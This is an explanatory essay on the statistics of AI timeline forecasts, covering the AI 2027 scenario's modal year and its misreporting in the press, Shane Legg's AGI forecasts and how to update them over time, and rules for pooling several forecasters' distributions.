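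If the penalty is the size of the miss in years, the best answer is the median. Moving the named date one day later brings it a day closer to every later outcome and a day further from every earlier one, so the move reduces the expected penalty until half the probability lies on each side. If the penalty is the square of the miss, the best answer is the mean, which is more sensitive to a few very late outcomes. If all misses are equally bad, the best answer is the mode, the date around which probability is densest.

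The table below applies all three penalties to the running example. A hit means arrival within six months of the named date. The last column is the square root of the average squared miss.

| Date named | Chance of a hit | Average miss | Root-mean-square miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, 2.9 years | 11% | 6.2 years | 10.7 years |
| Median, 6 years | 8% | 5.3 years | 9.4 years |
| Mean, 8.7 years | 5% | 5.7 years | 9.0 years |

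The mode is the best choice for someone betting on a single year, though even that bet loses about nine times in ten. The median is the date by which the capability is as likely as not to have arrived. The mean is useful for estimating costs that build up over time. If a government pays $10 million a year for a monitoring programme until the capability arrives, it should expect to pay about $87 million in total, a figure that neither the mode nor the median gives.

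Planners often need a date other than the mean, median or mode. If each year of being unprepared does four times as much harm as each year of having prepared too early, the date that minimises expected harm is the one by which there is a 1/(1 + 4) = 20% chance of arrival. In the running example that is 2.9 years, which is almost exactly the mode, but only by coincidence. This difference in harm helps explain why people who worry about AI like to talk about the early part of a distribution.

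### What economists report when asked for one number

*Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) examines which number experts give when nobody tells them whether to report a mean, median or mode. It uses the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American survey in which economists predict growth and inflation. Each respondent gives a single prediction and also divides 100% probability among a set of ranges.

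Probabilities for ranges limit where the mean and median can be, but don't determine either exactly. Suppose an economist gives a 30% chance to growth of 1–2%, a 50% chance to 2–3% and a 20% chance to 3–4%. The median must lie between 2% and 3%, and the mean between 1.9% and 2.9%. If the economist also names 3.3% as a single prediction, that number can't be the mean or the median of the same forecast.

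Engelberg and colleagues found that most single predictions were close to the centre of the same person's distribution. When a prediction was not close to the centre, it usually implied a more favourable outlook for the economy than the person's probabilities did.

That is fairly reassuring about economists, but less so about AI forecasters. Next year's growth has a roughly symmetric distribution, so its mean, median and mode nearly coincide. A prediction close to one is close to all three, so the survey can't show which one the economists meant. With a distribution like the running example, not knowing which one a forecaster meant leaves a gap of almost six years. It also isn't obvious which way AI forecasters would lean, since an early date is good news to some and terrible news to others.

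### The year in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes AI systems automating coding early in 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. This well-known date began as a median but had become a mode by publication. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that the timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median when they started writing in early 2024. Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028 in February 2025, and the scenario came out that April with its year unchanged.

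The group disclosed this in the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, where Scott Alexander wrote that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, that Kokotajlo's median was now 2028, and that changing the scenario would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four outcomes in five would be slower. The most likely year can fall this early in a distribution, as the mode does in the running example.

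Far more people saw the title than the launch post. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's page on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

### How a short delay became seven years

The group released a new model at the end of December 2025, and in early January newspapers reported that it had retreated from its earlier forecast. A Guardian article, which the Irish Examiner reproduced as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, began by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s rather than in 2027, and expected superintelligence in 2034.

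Inc. wrote in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now forecast superintelligence for 2034. In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and only in one of the two endings. Inc. therefore compared two different events as well as two different statistics.

Several of the articles compared the group's old mode with the new model's output when every input was set to its median. They presented that output as Kokotajlo's view, but the AI Futures Project pointed out in its correction that the inputs were Lifland's, which its website displayed by default. The later date was therefore a different statistic based on a different person's inputs, and it came from a model rather than anyone's overall judgement.

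Like-for-like comparisons for TED-AI, the group's term for AI on a par with top human experts, give much smaller delays:

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| Press reports, for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

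The newspapers were right that the forecast had moved later. When it announced the new model, the AI Futures Project reported that the median for full automation of coding had moved by roughly three to five years. But The Independent also quoted Kokotajlo as saying that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", so its readers had reason not to count the delay from 2027.

The group wrote that the comparison was wrong but an easy mistake to make, since "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". It also changed the website to display Kokotajlo's inputs first. A journalist on a deadline will compare the two dates that are easiest to find, which here were the one in the title and the website's default.

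### A model run with every input at its median

A model's output with every input at its median is a different statistic from the model's median output, though the two are easy to confuse. They are often close, but the AI Futures Project warns that they sometimes differ significantly.

Suppose an AI capability requires two successive stages of research, and each stage is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6 years. The median for each stage is 2 years, so a model run at the medians gives 4 years. But the two stages can combine in nine equally likely ways, with totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, so the median total is 7 years. The work finishes within 4 years only if neither stage takes 6 years, which has a 4 in 9 chance.

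The error can also make the date too late. If the stages are instead rival approaches, and the capability arrives as soon as either succeeds, using each approach's median time gives 2 years. But in five of the nine combinations at least one approach takes 1 year, so the median is 1 year.

A single run is useful because a reader can follow it and see what each input does, but its date shouldn't appear in a table or headline as the model's median. The difference between the two dates can be small. One of the group's methods from November 2026 gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation includes the uncertainty in the inputs.

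### The forecasts from 2025 to August 2026

Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution had its mode in 2028 but only a 27% chance of TED-AI by then. Its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Forethought calculated that 28% of the probability falls in the current American presidential term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after that, and 24% in all later terms combined.

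Kokotajlo's most likely year is therefore in the current term, while his most likely term is the next one, even though both come from the same curve. The mode, unlike the median, depends on how finely one divides the calendar, so "most likely" means little without the length of the period.

The group has published its medians for TED-AI more regularly than almost anyone else:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
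|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The April 2026 dates come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI agents had improved at coding faster than the group expected. The forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August.

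Even when every forecast in a series is a median, the forecasts can rest on different assumptions. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had never been clear about whether their forecasts allowed for slowdowns in development. Their supplementary material implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed no slowdowns. They wrote that all their forecasts from then on would assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Part of any change in their medians between April and August could therefore come from the new assumption rather than from new evidence.

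Older entries in the AI Futures Project's records are even less certain. For 2018 the group lists Kokotajlo's median as 2070, which it inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 that he had entered on Metaculus. That inference depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and a lognormal as wide as the one in the running example would put the median at around 2052. The group marks its figure as a guess, but on a graph of medians over time it looks the same as the other points.

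### "In 2027 after all"

On 10 November 2026 the group published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

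The title contains no probability and no condition. In the text, the forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will likely arrive during 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the forecasters give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. That range, which presumably reflects differences between the forecasters, is symmetric around 50%, so the chance that TED-AI does not arrive before 2028 is also 35–65%. The same numbers would equally support a headline saying that it probably won't arrive by then.

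An "intelligence explosion" is a process, though, so the title could refer to its beginning. If AI systems take over AI research in 2027, the process will have begun by any reasonable definition, even if it doesn't reach TED-AI that year. Leaving out the condition is harder to defend. Suppose "likely" means a 60% chance if there is no deliberate slowdown, and a slowdown would prevent SAR from arriving in 2027. A 17% chance of a slowdown would then be enough to bring the overall chance below 50%. The same post calls for a pause, so its authors were hoping the condition would not be met.

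The post's list of supporting dates also mixes statistics. The group's main model, restricted to simulated histories that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027 for SAR. Extending the trend in engineers' self-reported speedup from AI gives mid-2028, but that is the date when a single line reaches a threshold, not a median. The dates are useful as a rough check on each other, but it would be a mistake to average them or treat their spread as an 80% interval.

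Readers soon shortened the forecast further. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, quotes the 35–65% correctly and then sums it up: "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." He replies that he doesn't think this is likely, but a forecaster who gives 35% doesn't think TED-AI by the end of 2027 is likely either. Tadepalli does disagree with the group, because he doubts that faster AI research at one company is evidence that AI will soon master other fields. A reader would need Tadepalli's probability as well as theirs to see how large that disagreement is.

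Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If he means 45% and the group means 60%, they differ by 15 percentage points, but a reader who sorts people by whether they "predict 2027" would put them on opposite sides. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline scenario instead of one possibility.

### Setting a scenario in the most likely year

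A scenario needs a date, and critics of *AI 2027* think it uses the wrong one. In one forum discussion, a reader called it a bit disingenuous to use the most likely year when Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, and thought 2029 or 2030 was the obvious choice. The reader also feared that if 2027 passed quietly, the public would dismiss the authors as always wrong and miss the point of the story.

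Forethought similarly worries that, although academics may hope listeners take a named year as a median, most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. A mode does badly by that standard. In the running example, there is an 80% chance that the mode passes without the event, and on Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution, there was a 73% chance that 2028 would end without TED-AI.

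Lifland argues that using the mode is fine if the authors are open about it and the year lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of their forecast. The running example passes this test. A lognormal fails it once σ exceeds about 1.04, which happens when the 90% date is more than 3.8 times as far away as the median. Many published AI forecasts are at least that wide, so they would fail. Lifland also gave the practical reasons that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view and that rewriting a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. He added that it might have been reasonable to push for a year between his own view and Kokotajlo's.

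Others defended the early date itself. One argued that people should hear about a serious danger that could come much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't. This is the reasoning behind the 20% date above, and it is sound as long as the audience knows the date is a warning. Another compared the scenario to a project that takes four months when planned step by step, although its manager expects six because something always goes wrong. That describes well how such scenarios are written, but it also shows why their dates tend to be too early.

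Suppose AI progress has three independent stages, and the length of each follows a gamma distribution with a most likely value of 1 year and an average of 2. A scenario that gives each stage its most likely length ends after 3 years, but the most likely total is 5 years, and the chance of finishing within 3 is 8%. Lifland has said that the group's "mode" meant the most likely year in the whole forecast rather than the sum of each stage's most likely length, so *AI 2027* may not have this fault. Anyone who builds a scenario one step at a time should still check its final date against a separate forecast.

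Choosing the most likely outcome causes the same problem for events as for dates. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely course will leave it out every month, yet it has a 63% chance of happening at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027. He thought the scenario probably contained too few surprises for this reason.

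One advantage of a dated story over a distribution is that people can measure reality against it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress during 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August 2026, the group's estimate of the pace was 70–90%. This comparison works equally well whether the scenario's year was a mode, a median or an arbitrary choice.

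The critics' complaint is therefore stronger against the title than the story. A subtitle could have said that 2027 was the lead author's most likely year and that he thought the chance of arrival would reach 50% in 2028. For the running example, the equivalent is "there is a 50% chance of arrival within 6 years; the most likely single moment is about 3 years away, but the chance of arrival by then is only 20%". A journalist who shortens that sentence will probably keep the first half, which is what the forecaster stated.

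## Checking a stated forecast and updating it as years pass

On 31 December 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wrote on his blog that he was leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged, as a lognormal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". A mean and a mode are poor choices for a forecast's headline date, but together they determine the whole lognormal curve. Anyone can therefore calculate the probabilities he left out, compare them with what he said elsewhere, and see how the forecast should have changed in the fifteen years since.

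### Rebuilding the curve

A lognormal describes a waiting time, so the wait needs a starting date. Suppose it starts at the beginning of 2012, and take each year he named to mean the start of that year. The mean is then 16 years and the mode 13. Dividing the formula for the mean by the formula for the mode removes μ and leaves

mean / mode = e^(3σ²/2), so σ² = (2/3) ln(mean / mode).

Here σ² = (2/3) ln(16/13) ≈ 0.138, and σ ≈ 0.37. The median is 16 / e^(σ²/2) ≈ 14.9 years, which is late 2026. The 80% interval extends a factor of e^(1.2816 × 0.372) ≈ 1.61 either side of the median, from 9.3 to 24 years, or about 2021 to 2036.

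Legg also gave percentiles directly that year. When Alexander Kruel asked him for the dates by which human-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, he answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. (Kruel's interviews ran from 2011 into 2012, but a LessWrong listing gave this one's age as 14 years in October 2025, which suggests 2011.) No lognormal counted from 2012 fits all three dates exactly, but one with σ ≈ 0.72 comes close.

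| | Blog, December 2011 | Interview, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% date | About 2021 | 2018 |
| Median | Late 2026 | 2028 |
| 90% date | About 2036 | 2050 |
| Width of the 80% interval | 15 years | 32 years |
| Mode | 2025 | About 2021 or 2022 |
| Mean | 2028 | About 2032 |

The medians are only a year apart, but the interview's interval is about twice as wide. In the interview, Legg gave a 10% chance of arrival before 2018 and a 10% chance after 2050. The blog's lognormal assigns each a probability of less than 1%.

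### Can both statements be right?

The starting date could explain some of the difference. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Patel asked Legg in 2023 how he had arrived at the forecast, and Legg replied that he first formed these beliefs around 2001. If the wait starts in 2000 instead of 2012, the mean is 28 years and the mode is 25, which makes σ about 0.27. The median is still late 2026, but the 80% interval becomes 2019 to 2038, more than four years wider than before. The curve therefore has a third parameter, the starting date, which Legg didn't give.

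Starting the count even earlier, in 1956 as Davidson did, widens the interval further to 2013–2044, nearly as wide as the interview's range. But that curve also gives an 8% chance that human-level AI had arrived before Legg wrote the post, which he can't have meant.

Rounding explains less. If "2028" meant the end of that year and "2025" the beginning, the interval would run from 2021 to late 2038, which would account for the one-year gap between the medians but not for a 90% date of 2050.

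The two forecasts also assumed different conditions. Kruel's interview question assumed no wars, no disasters and favourable political and economic development, which removes more obstacles than the "nothing crazy" condition on Legg's blog. Legg's late dates should therefore have been earlier in the interview than on the blog, but they were much later.

A more promising explanation is that Legg had a different event in mind. In the same interview, he called "human level" a rather vague term. If he allowed for several meanings when he answered Kruel but only one on his blog, the interview's range should be wider. Nothing he wrote confirms that he did, though.

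A distribution that isn't lognormal can fit all five numbers, because the interview's percentiles alone allow any mean from 2024 onwards. But it is hard to imagine anyone believing the distribution this requires. To keep the mean at 2028, the 40% of probability between 2028 and 2050 would have to average about 2030, with the last 10% bunched just after 2050.

Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, gave the same two dates as the blog and added a "90% credibility region" of 2018 to 2036, so the blog's narrow range was not just a side effect of stating a mean and a mode. For a lognormal fitted to those dates and counted from 2010, the shortest range containing 90% of the probability is 2018 to 2037, almost exactly what he wrote. The range that leaves 5% in each tail is 2019 to 2040, so a reader who assumed equal tails would wrongly conclude that he had made an error.

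In a comment on the 2009 post, Carl Shulman objected that such a confident range needed an explanation of why other knowledgeable people disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew with the relevant background had similar estimates, but admitted that this was quite likely selection bias. He may have later widened his range in the interview because of this objection, but if so, he should not have called the forecast unchanged in December. He may also have remembered 2018 as his early date but forgotten its percentile, since the 2009 curve gives only about a 2% chance of arrival before that year.

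So the two forecasts agree on the centre but contradict each other on the width. Even the wider one was narrow by the standards of its time. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, which summarises the series of 37 interviews, reports median dates of 2025, 2035 and 2070 among those who gave full answers.

### When the event hasn't happened yet

Each year without arrival rules out part of the original distribution. The forecaster should remove that part and scale up the rest until it adds up to 100% again. If F(t) is the original chance of arrival by time t, and the event has not happened by time s, then

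chance of arrival by t = [F(t) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)].

In the running example, if the capability has not arrived by year 6, the chance that it arrives by year 18 is (90% − 50%) / 50% = 80%. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy uses the same principle.

Legg's lognormal gave a 50% chance of arrival by late 2026. If nobody counts AGI as having arrived by December 2026, each later period becomes twice as likely as it was, and the old 75th percentile, early 2031, becomes the new median. The table applies only this update, with no other evidence about AI:

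| Date of update | Original chance of arrival by then | Updated median | Updated chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2012 | 0% | Late 2026 | 64% |
| October 2023 | 26% | Late 2028 | 51% |
| December 2025 | 43% | Mid-2030 | 37% |
| December 2026 | 50% | Early 2031 | 27% |

Legg could coherently leave the forecast unchanged from 2009 to 2011, because his curve gave almost no chance of arrival in those years. He can't do the same now without new evidence.

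The interview's wider curve moves much further, with its median going from 2028 to 2036 or 2037. The two forecasts' medians began a year apart and are now more than five years apart. In 2011, someone who cared only about the median could have ignored the difference in width, but that difference matters more as the wait gets longer.

All this assumes that AGI has not arrived, which people may dispute. Legg predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI's arrival when it happened. Legg's employer, Google DeepMind, was still calling AGI "close" in September 2026, so it didn't count AGI as having arrived (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that an existing system already qualifies should update less, and put the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 at 0.2 + 0.8 × 27% ≈ 42%.

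### Legg's 50% by 2028

When Patel read the 2011 forecast back to him in October 2023, Legg said there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He expected someone to tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, even though he had only said 50%. His figure is one percentage point below the 51% in the table, so he needed no new evidence to justify it.

In December 2025, on the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg again gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and pointed to his blog from 2009. The host praised his consistency. But the blog gave 2028 as the mean, and the curve he described there implied a 63% chance by the end of that year. By December 2025, after another two years without AGI, the chance implied by the 2011 curve had fallen to 37%. So although Legg repeated the same number, he had become more optimistic than his old forecast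 implied.

He may have had good reason to. To go from 37% to 50%, he needed evidence about 1.7 times as likely if AGI arrives by the end of 2028 as if it arrives later:

(0.63 / 0.37) × (0.50 / 0.50) ≈ 1.7.

If "by 2028" means by the start of that year, the old curve gives 26%, and the evidence has to be 2.9 times as likely. The interview's wider curve gives about 20% by the end of 2028, so the evidence has to be about 4 times as likely. AI progress between 2023 and 2025 could plausibly justify the smallest of these factors, and perhaps the others. But Legg cited his earlier forecast instead of the evidence.

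The forecasts could also be coherent without any new evidence if the event being forecast changed. Legg's 50% in 2025 was for "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive tasks people can typically do. He expected "full AGI", which covers everything human minds can achieve, including new theories in physics and great symphonies, three to six years later. If "roughly human level" in 2011 meant something between these two, the old curve's updated median of mid-2030 is consistent with the 2025 forecast, because it falls between 2028 for minimal AGI and 2031 to 2034 for full AGI.

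This explanation doesn't account for the change since 2023, because the definition he gave Patel is almost word for word his later definition of minimal AGI. He also proposed nearly the same test both times. An AI would first have to match typical human performance on many cognitive tasks, and then a team would look for a task that people can typically do but the AI fails. In 2025 he added that the team should get a month or two and be allowed to look inside the system. Fixing the definition and the test in advance makes the forecast much easier to check. The Decoder's headline, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, helpfully keeps the word "minimal".

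Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) names the evidence for its update. It concludes from the models released that year that most routes to full automation of AI research before 2028 would now need a breakthrough well above the existing trend. Readers can examine and dispute this reasoning, which they couldn't do if they were given only a date.

### How much longer to wait

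For how long a forecaster should expect to go on waiting, the shape of the curve matters more than it did at the start. The table shows the median further wait in the running example, for the three curves fitted earlier:

| Years without arrival | Lognormal | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| 2 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 18 | 6.6 | 8.2 | 1.5 |

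After two years the curves are almost indistinguishable. After 18 years, a forecaster with a lognormal or log-logistic should expect a longer further wait than at the outset, while one with the Weibull should expect arrival fairly soon. (The Weibull here matches the 10% and 50% dates. Fitting it to the 10% and 90% dates instead gives 3.7 years.)

The reason is the hazard rate, which is the density divided by the chance that the event hasn't happened yet. By year 18 the Weibull's hazard rate has risen to about 43% per year and is still rising. The lognormal's peaks at about 16% per year around year 6 and has fallen to 11% by year 18. A rising rate suits a project whose remaining steps are known and are getting done, while a falling rate suits a problem of unknown difficulty, because a long wait is evidence that the problem is hard.

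A chance of "never" strengthens that effect. If the forecaster in the running example began with a 20% chance that the capability never arrives, then after 18 years the chance that it ever will has dropped from 80% to

0.8 × 10% / (0.8 × 10% + 20%) ≈ 29%,

and the forecast no longer has a median date. Early on, the effect is smaller. In the 2011 forum thread *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, a commenter supposed that AI was 90% likely to be possible and, if so, equally likely to arrive at any time from 2000 to 2100. Half a century without AI would lower the 90% only to 82%, and it would still be 47% in 2090. People who dismissed AI because early predictions had failed were, on this model, updating far too much.

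The range can also widen as time passes. The AI Futures Project, when asked, said that another year of data should reduce the uncertainty in its forecasts on average, but that uncertainty could easily grow if arrival began to look later. In the running example with a lognormal, the 80% interval widens from 16 years at the start to 25 years after 18 years without arrival.

### Receding dates and moving goalposts

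Armstrong and Sotala found in 2012 that people tended to predict AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, no matter when they made the prediction. Legg's 2011 median was 15 years ahead, which fits this pattern. He has since kept the same year rather than moving it later, so the time remaining has shrunk.

A forecaster can honestly keep moving a predicted date later. Suppose the forecast median is 20 years, and 20 years pass without the predicted AI arriving. If the hazard rate is constant, the correct new median is another 20 years. It is about 16 years for a lognormal as wide as the running example, and about 6 for one as narrow as Legg's. The narrower the original distribution, the less justified the forecaster is in repeating "20 years" without explaining what changed.

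Repeated delays are more suspicious. If a forecaster updates correctly, each new median date has a 50% chance of passing before the predicted AI arrives, so there is a one in eight chance that three in a row will. That could be bad luck, or the forecasts could always be too early.

Correcting a model is another legitimate reason to move a forecast later. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog wrote that they trusted the group somewhat less after its forecast moved from 2027 to 2031, which doubled the wait as counted from 2023. Less than a year passing without the predicted event could not justify a move that large, but the group had published the model changes that caused most of it, so readers could judge those changes. The same reader asked for smaller milestones with named forecasters and dates, which would let people see sooner whether an update was reasonable.

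Moving the goalposts means changing the event being forecast after seeing how things are going. A sceptic does this by adding a requirement once an AI system has met the old one. A forecaster does it by switching to an easier event as the deadline approaches, and may keep the same date. Legg's "50% by 2028" would be an example if he had meant full AGI in 2011 and switched to minimal AGI because time was running out. His 2011 wording is too vague to rule this out, though his definition has been stable since at least 2023.

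### A checklist for any published forecast

1. Write down the event, the conditions, the chance of never and the date of the forecast. If the forecaster names a curve such as a lognormal, look for the date from which the wait counts, and try two starting dates if there isn't one.
2. Label every number as a mean, median, mode or percentile. For a range, find out how much probability it contains and whether the two tails are equal.
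3. Check that the cumulative probability never falls as the deadline gets later, and that a harder milestone is never likelier than an easier one it includes.
4. Rebuild the curve and calculate at least one number the forecaster didn't give, such as the 90% date. Compare it with other statements by the same person.
5. If they conflict, work out how much of the gap rounding, different conditions or a different definition could explain, and in which direction.
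6. Update the old forecast for the time that has passed without arrival, using more than one curve. Then compare it with the forecaster's latest statement, and ask what evidence or correction accounts for the difference.
7. Put the old and new definitions side by side before calling the forecaster consistent, or accusing them of changing their mind.

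## Combining several people's distributions

In Habryka's 2023 dialogue, the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Ajeya Cotra (Open Philanthropy) and Ege Erdil (the research group Epoch) gave median forecasts of 4, 13 and 40 years until AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Getting one forecast from the three requires pooling, which means combining their distributions into one. The pooled chance that AI reaches that point within 5 years is about 25% under one common rule and about 6% under another.

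### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

Each forecaster's cumulative probability is a rising curve on a graph with dates along the bottom. Vertical averaging pools the curves by averaging the probabilities that the forecasters give for a particular date. Horizontal averaging pools them by averaging the dates at which the forecasters reach a particular probability, such as 10%.

The curves in Habryka's dialogue are rough, so for illustration we assume that each is a lognormal as wide as the running example, with an 80% interval from a third of the median to three times the median.

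| | Median | 80% interval | Arrival within 5 years | Arrival in years 10 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 1.3–12 | 60% | 13% |
| Cotra | 13 years | 4.3–39 | 13% | 46% |
| Erdil | 40 years | 13–120 | 1% | 32% |
| Average of the probabilities | 13 years | 2.4–67 | 25% | 30% |
| Average of the dates | 19 years | 6.3–57 | 6% | 48% |

Averaging the dates puts more probability on years 10 to 30 than any of the three forecasters does. It also removes nearly all of the 60% that Kokotajlo puts on the first 5 years. Any forecast that gives him a one-in-three chance of being right should put at least a third of that 60%, or 20%, on those years.

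The distortion grows when forecasters are more certain. Suppose each 80% interval ran only from two-thirds of the median to one and a half times it. Averaging the dates would then put 80% of the probability between about years 13 and 28. Kokotajlo would give that period almost no chance, Cotra 53% and Erdil 14%. Averaging the probabilities would give it 22%, and the pooled density would have a separate peak for each forecaster.

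Both methods produce the same mean, here about 27 years, but different spreads. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, give the variance of the averaged probabilities as

average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

The second term is the disagreement between forecasters, which averaging the dates leaves out. If Erdil moved all his percentiles 100 years later, the averaged dates would all move 33 years later, but the 80% interval would stay the same width.

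### Rival views or noise

Howerton and colleagues wrote for epidemic planners, who often have to combine models before anyone can check which method of combining them works best. They argue that the choice should depend on how planners interpret the disagreement between forecasts. Averaging probabilities treats each forecast as a different way the future could go, whereas averaging dates treats each one as a noisy estimate of a single underlying distribution, so that errors in opposite directions cancel.

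The forecasters in Habryka's dialogue disagreed both in degree and about whether the underlying model was right. Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from a model in which the main question is how much computing power AGI needs, and they agreed that their differences were of degree, so averaging their two dates, to get 8.5 years, is defensible. Erdil gave only a 50% chance that a model of this kind includes most of what matters. He said he would agree with Cotra if he thought it was basically right, and he expected a much longer wait if it was wrong. Averaging his date with the others gives a date that fits neither case, so it is better to average the probabilities when combining all three forecasts.

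Track records from other fields conflict. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013), Lichtendahl and colleagues found that averaging quantiles (the equivalent of averaging dates) did better than averaging probabilities on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (2022), Cooke found the opposite in 49 studies of expert judgement in many fields. He applied the calibration test described earlier, which compares experts' percentiles with known answers. Averaged quantiles failed it at the 5% level in 28 of the 49 studies, and averaged probabilities failed in 2.

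The experts' poor calibration probably explains much of Cooke's result. Averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated people who disagree gives a range that is too wide. But only 26% of the 530 experts in Cooke's data passed the calibration test individually, and when people's ranges are too narrow, the extra width helps correct this. AI forecasters' ranges are probably too narrow as well, which is another reason to average their probabilities.

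That rule has exceptions. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, cites evidence that averaging quantiles does better when individual forecasts have large biases. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, compare averaging probabilities with averaging quantiles and describe mixed results for electricity prices and a near tie for wave heights. They propose averaging along a slanted line between the vertical direction (probabilities) and the horizontal one (quantiles), using past outcomes to set the angle. Forecasters can't set the angle this way for AGI arrival dates, because AGI has no past arrivals.

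A common shortcut is to collect only each person's median and average those, which gives the same median as averaging the dates. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that pooling the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and then taking the median was a 29% improvement on combining the medians directly. For the three AI forecasters, the two methods give medians of 13 and 19 years.

### The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds

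An analyst who has chosen to combine probabilities still needs a rule for doing so. The simplest is the arithmetic mean. Another is the median, which is the middle answer. A third is the geometric mean of odds, for which the analyst converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability.

Adamczewski compares the two means on a pair of small examples:

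| Two forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

One forecaster thinks the event is ten times less likely in the second row than in the first. The arithmetic mean hardly changes, while the geometric mean of odds falls by two-thirds. That larger drop is good if the forecaster who said 0.1% had good evidence, but not if they were overconfident.

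The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean. If one expert is right and nobody knows which, the arithmetic mean is correct. It also keeps the probabilities of all possible outcomes adding up to 100%, which the geometric mean of odds may not. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives every event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

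Forecasts of dates have the same problem, and it can be much larger. For the three AI forecasters, the geometric mean of odds gives a 37% chance of arrival by year 10 and 87% by year 30, which leaves 50% for the years between. Applying the same rule directly to their probabilities for that period (13%, 46% and 32%) gives 28%. The median is also inconsistent, giving 46% by subtraction and 32% directly. The arithmetic mean gives 30% either way.

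A commenter on the post replied with a lottery example. If nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1 in 20 million. One absurdly high answer can ruin the arithmetic mean of small probabilities, and one absurdly low answer can ruin the geometric mean of odds. This matters when pooling estimates of catastrophic risk, where honest answers differ by factors of a thousand.

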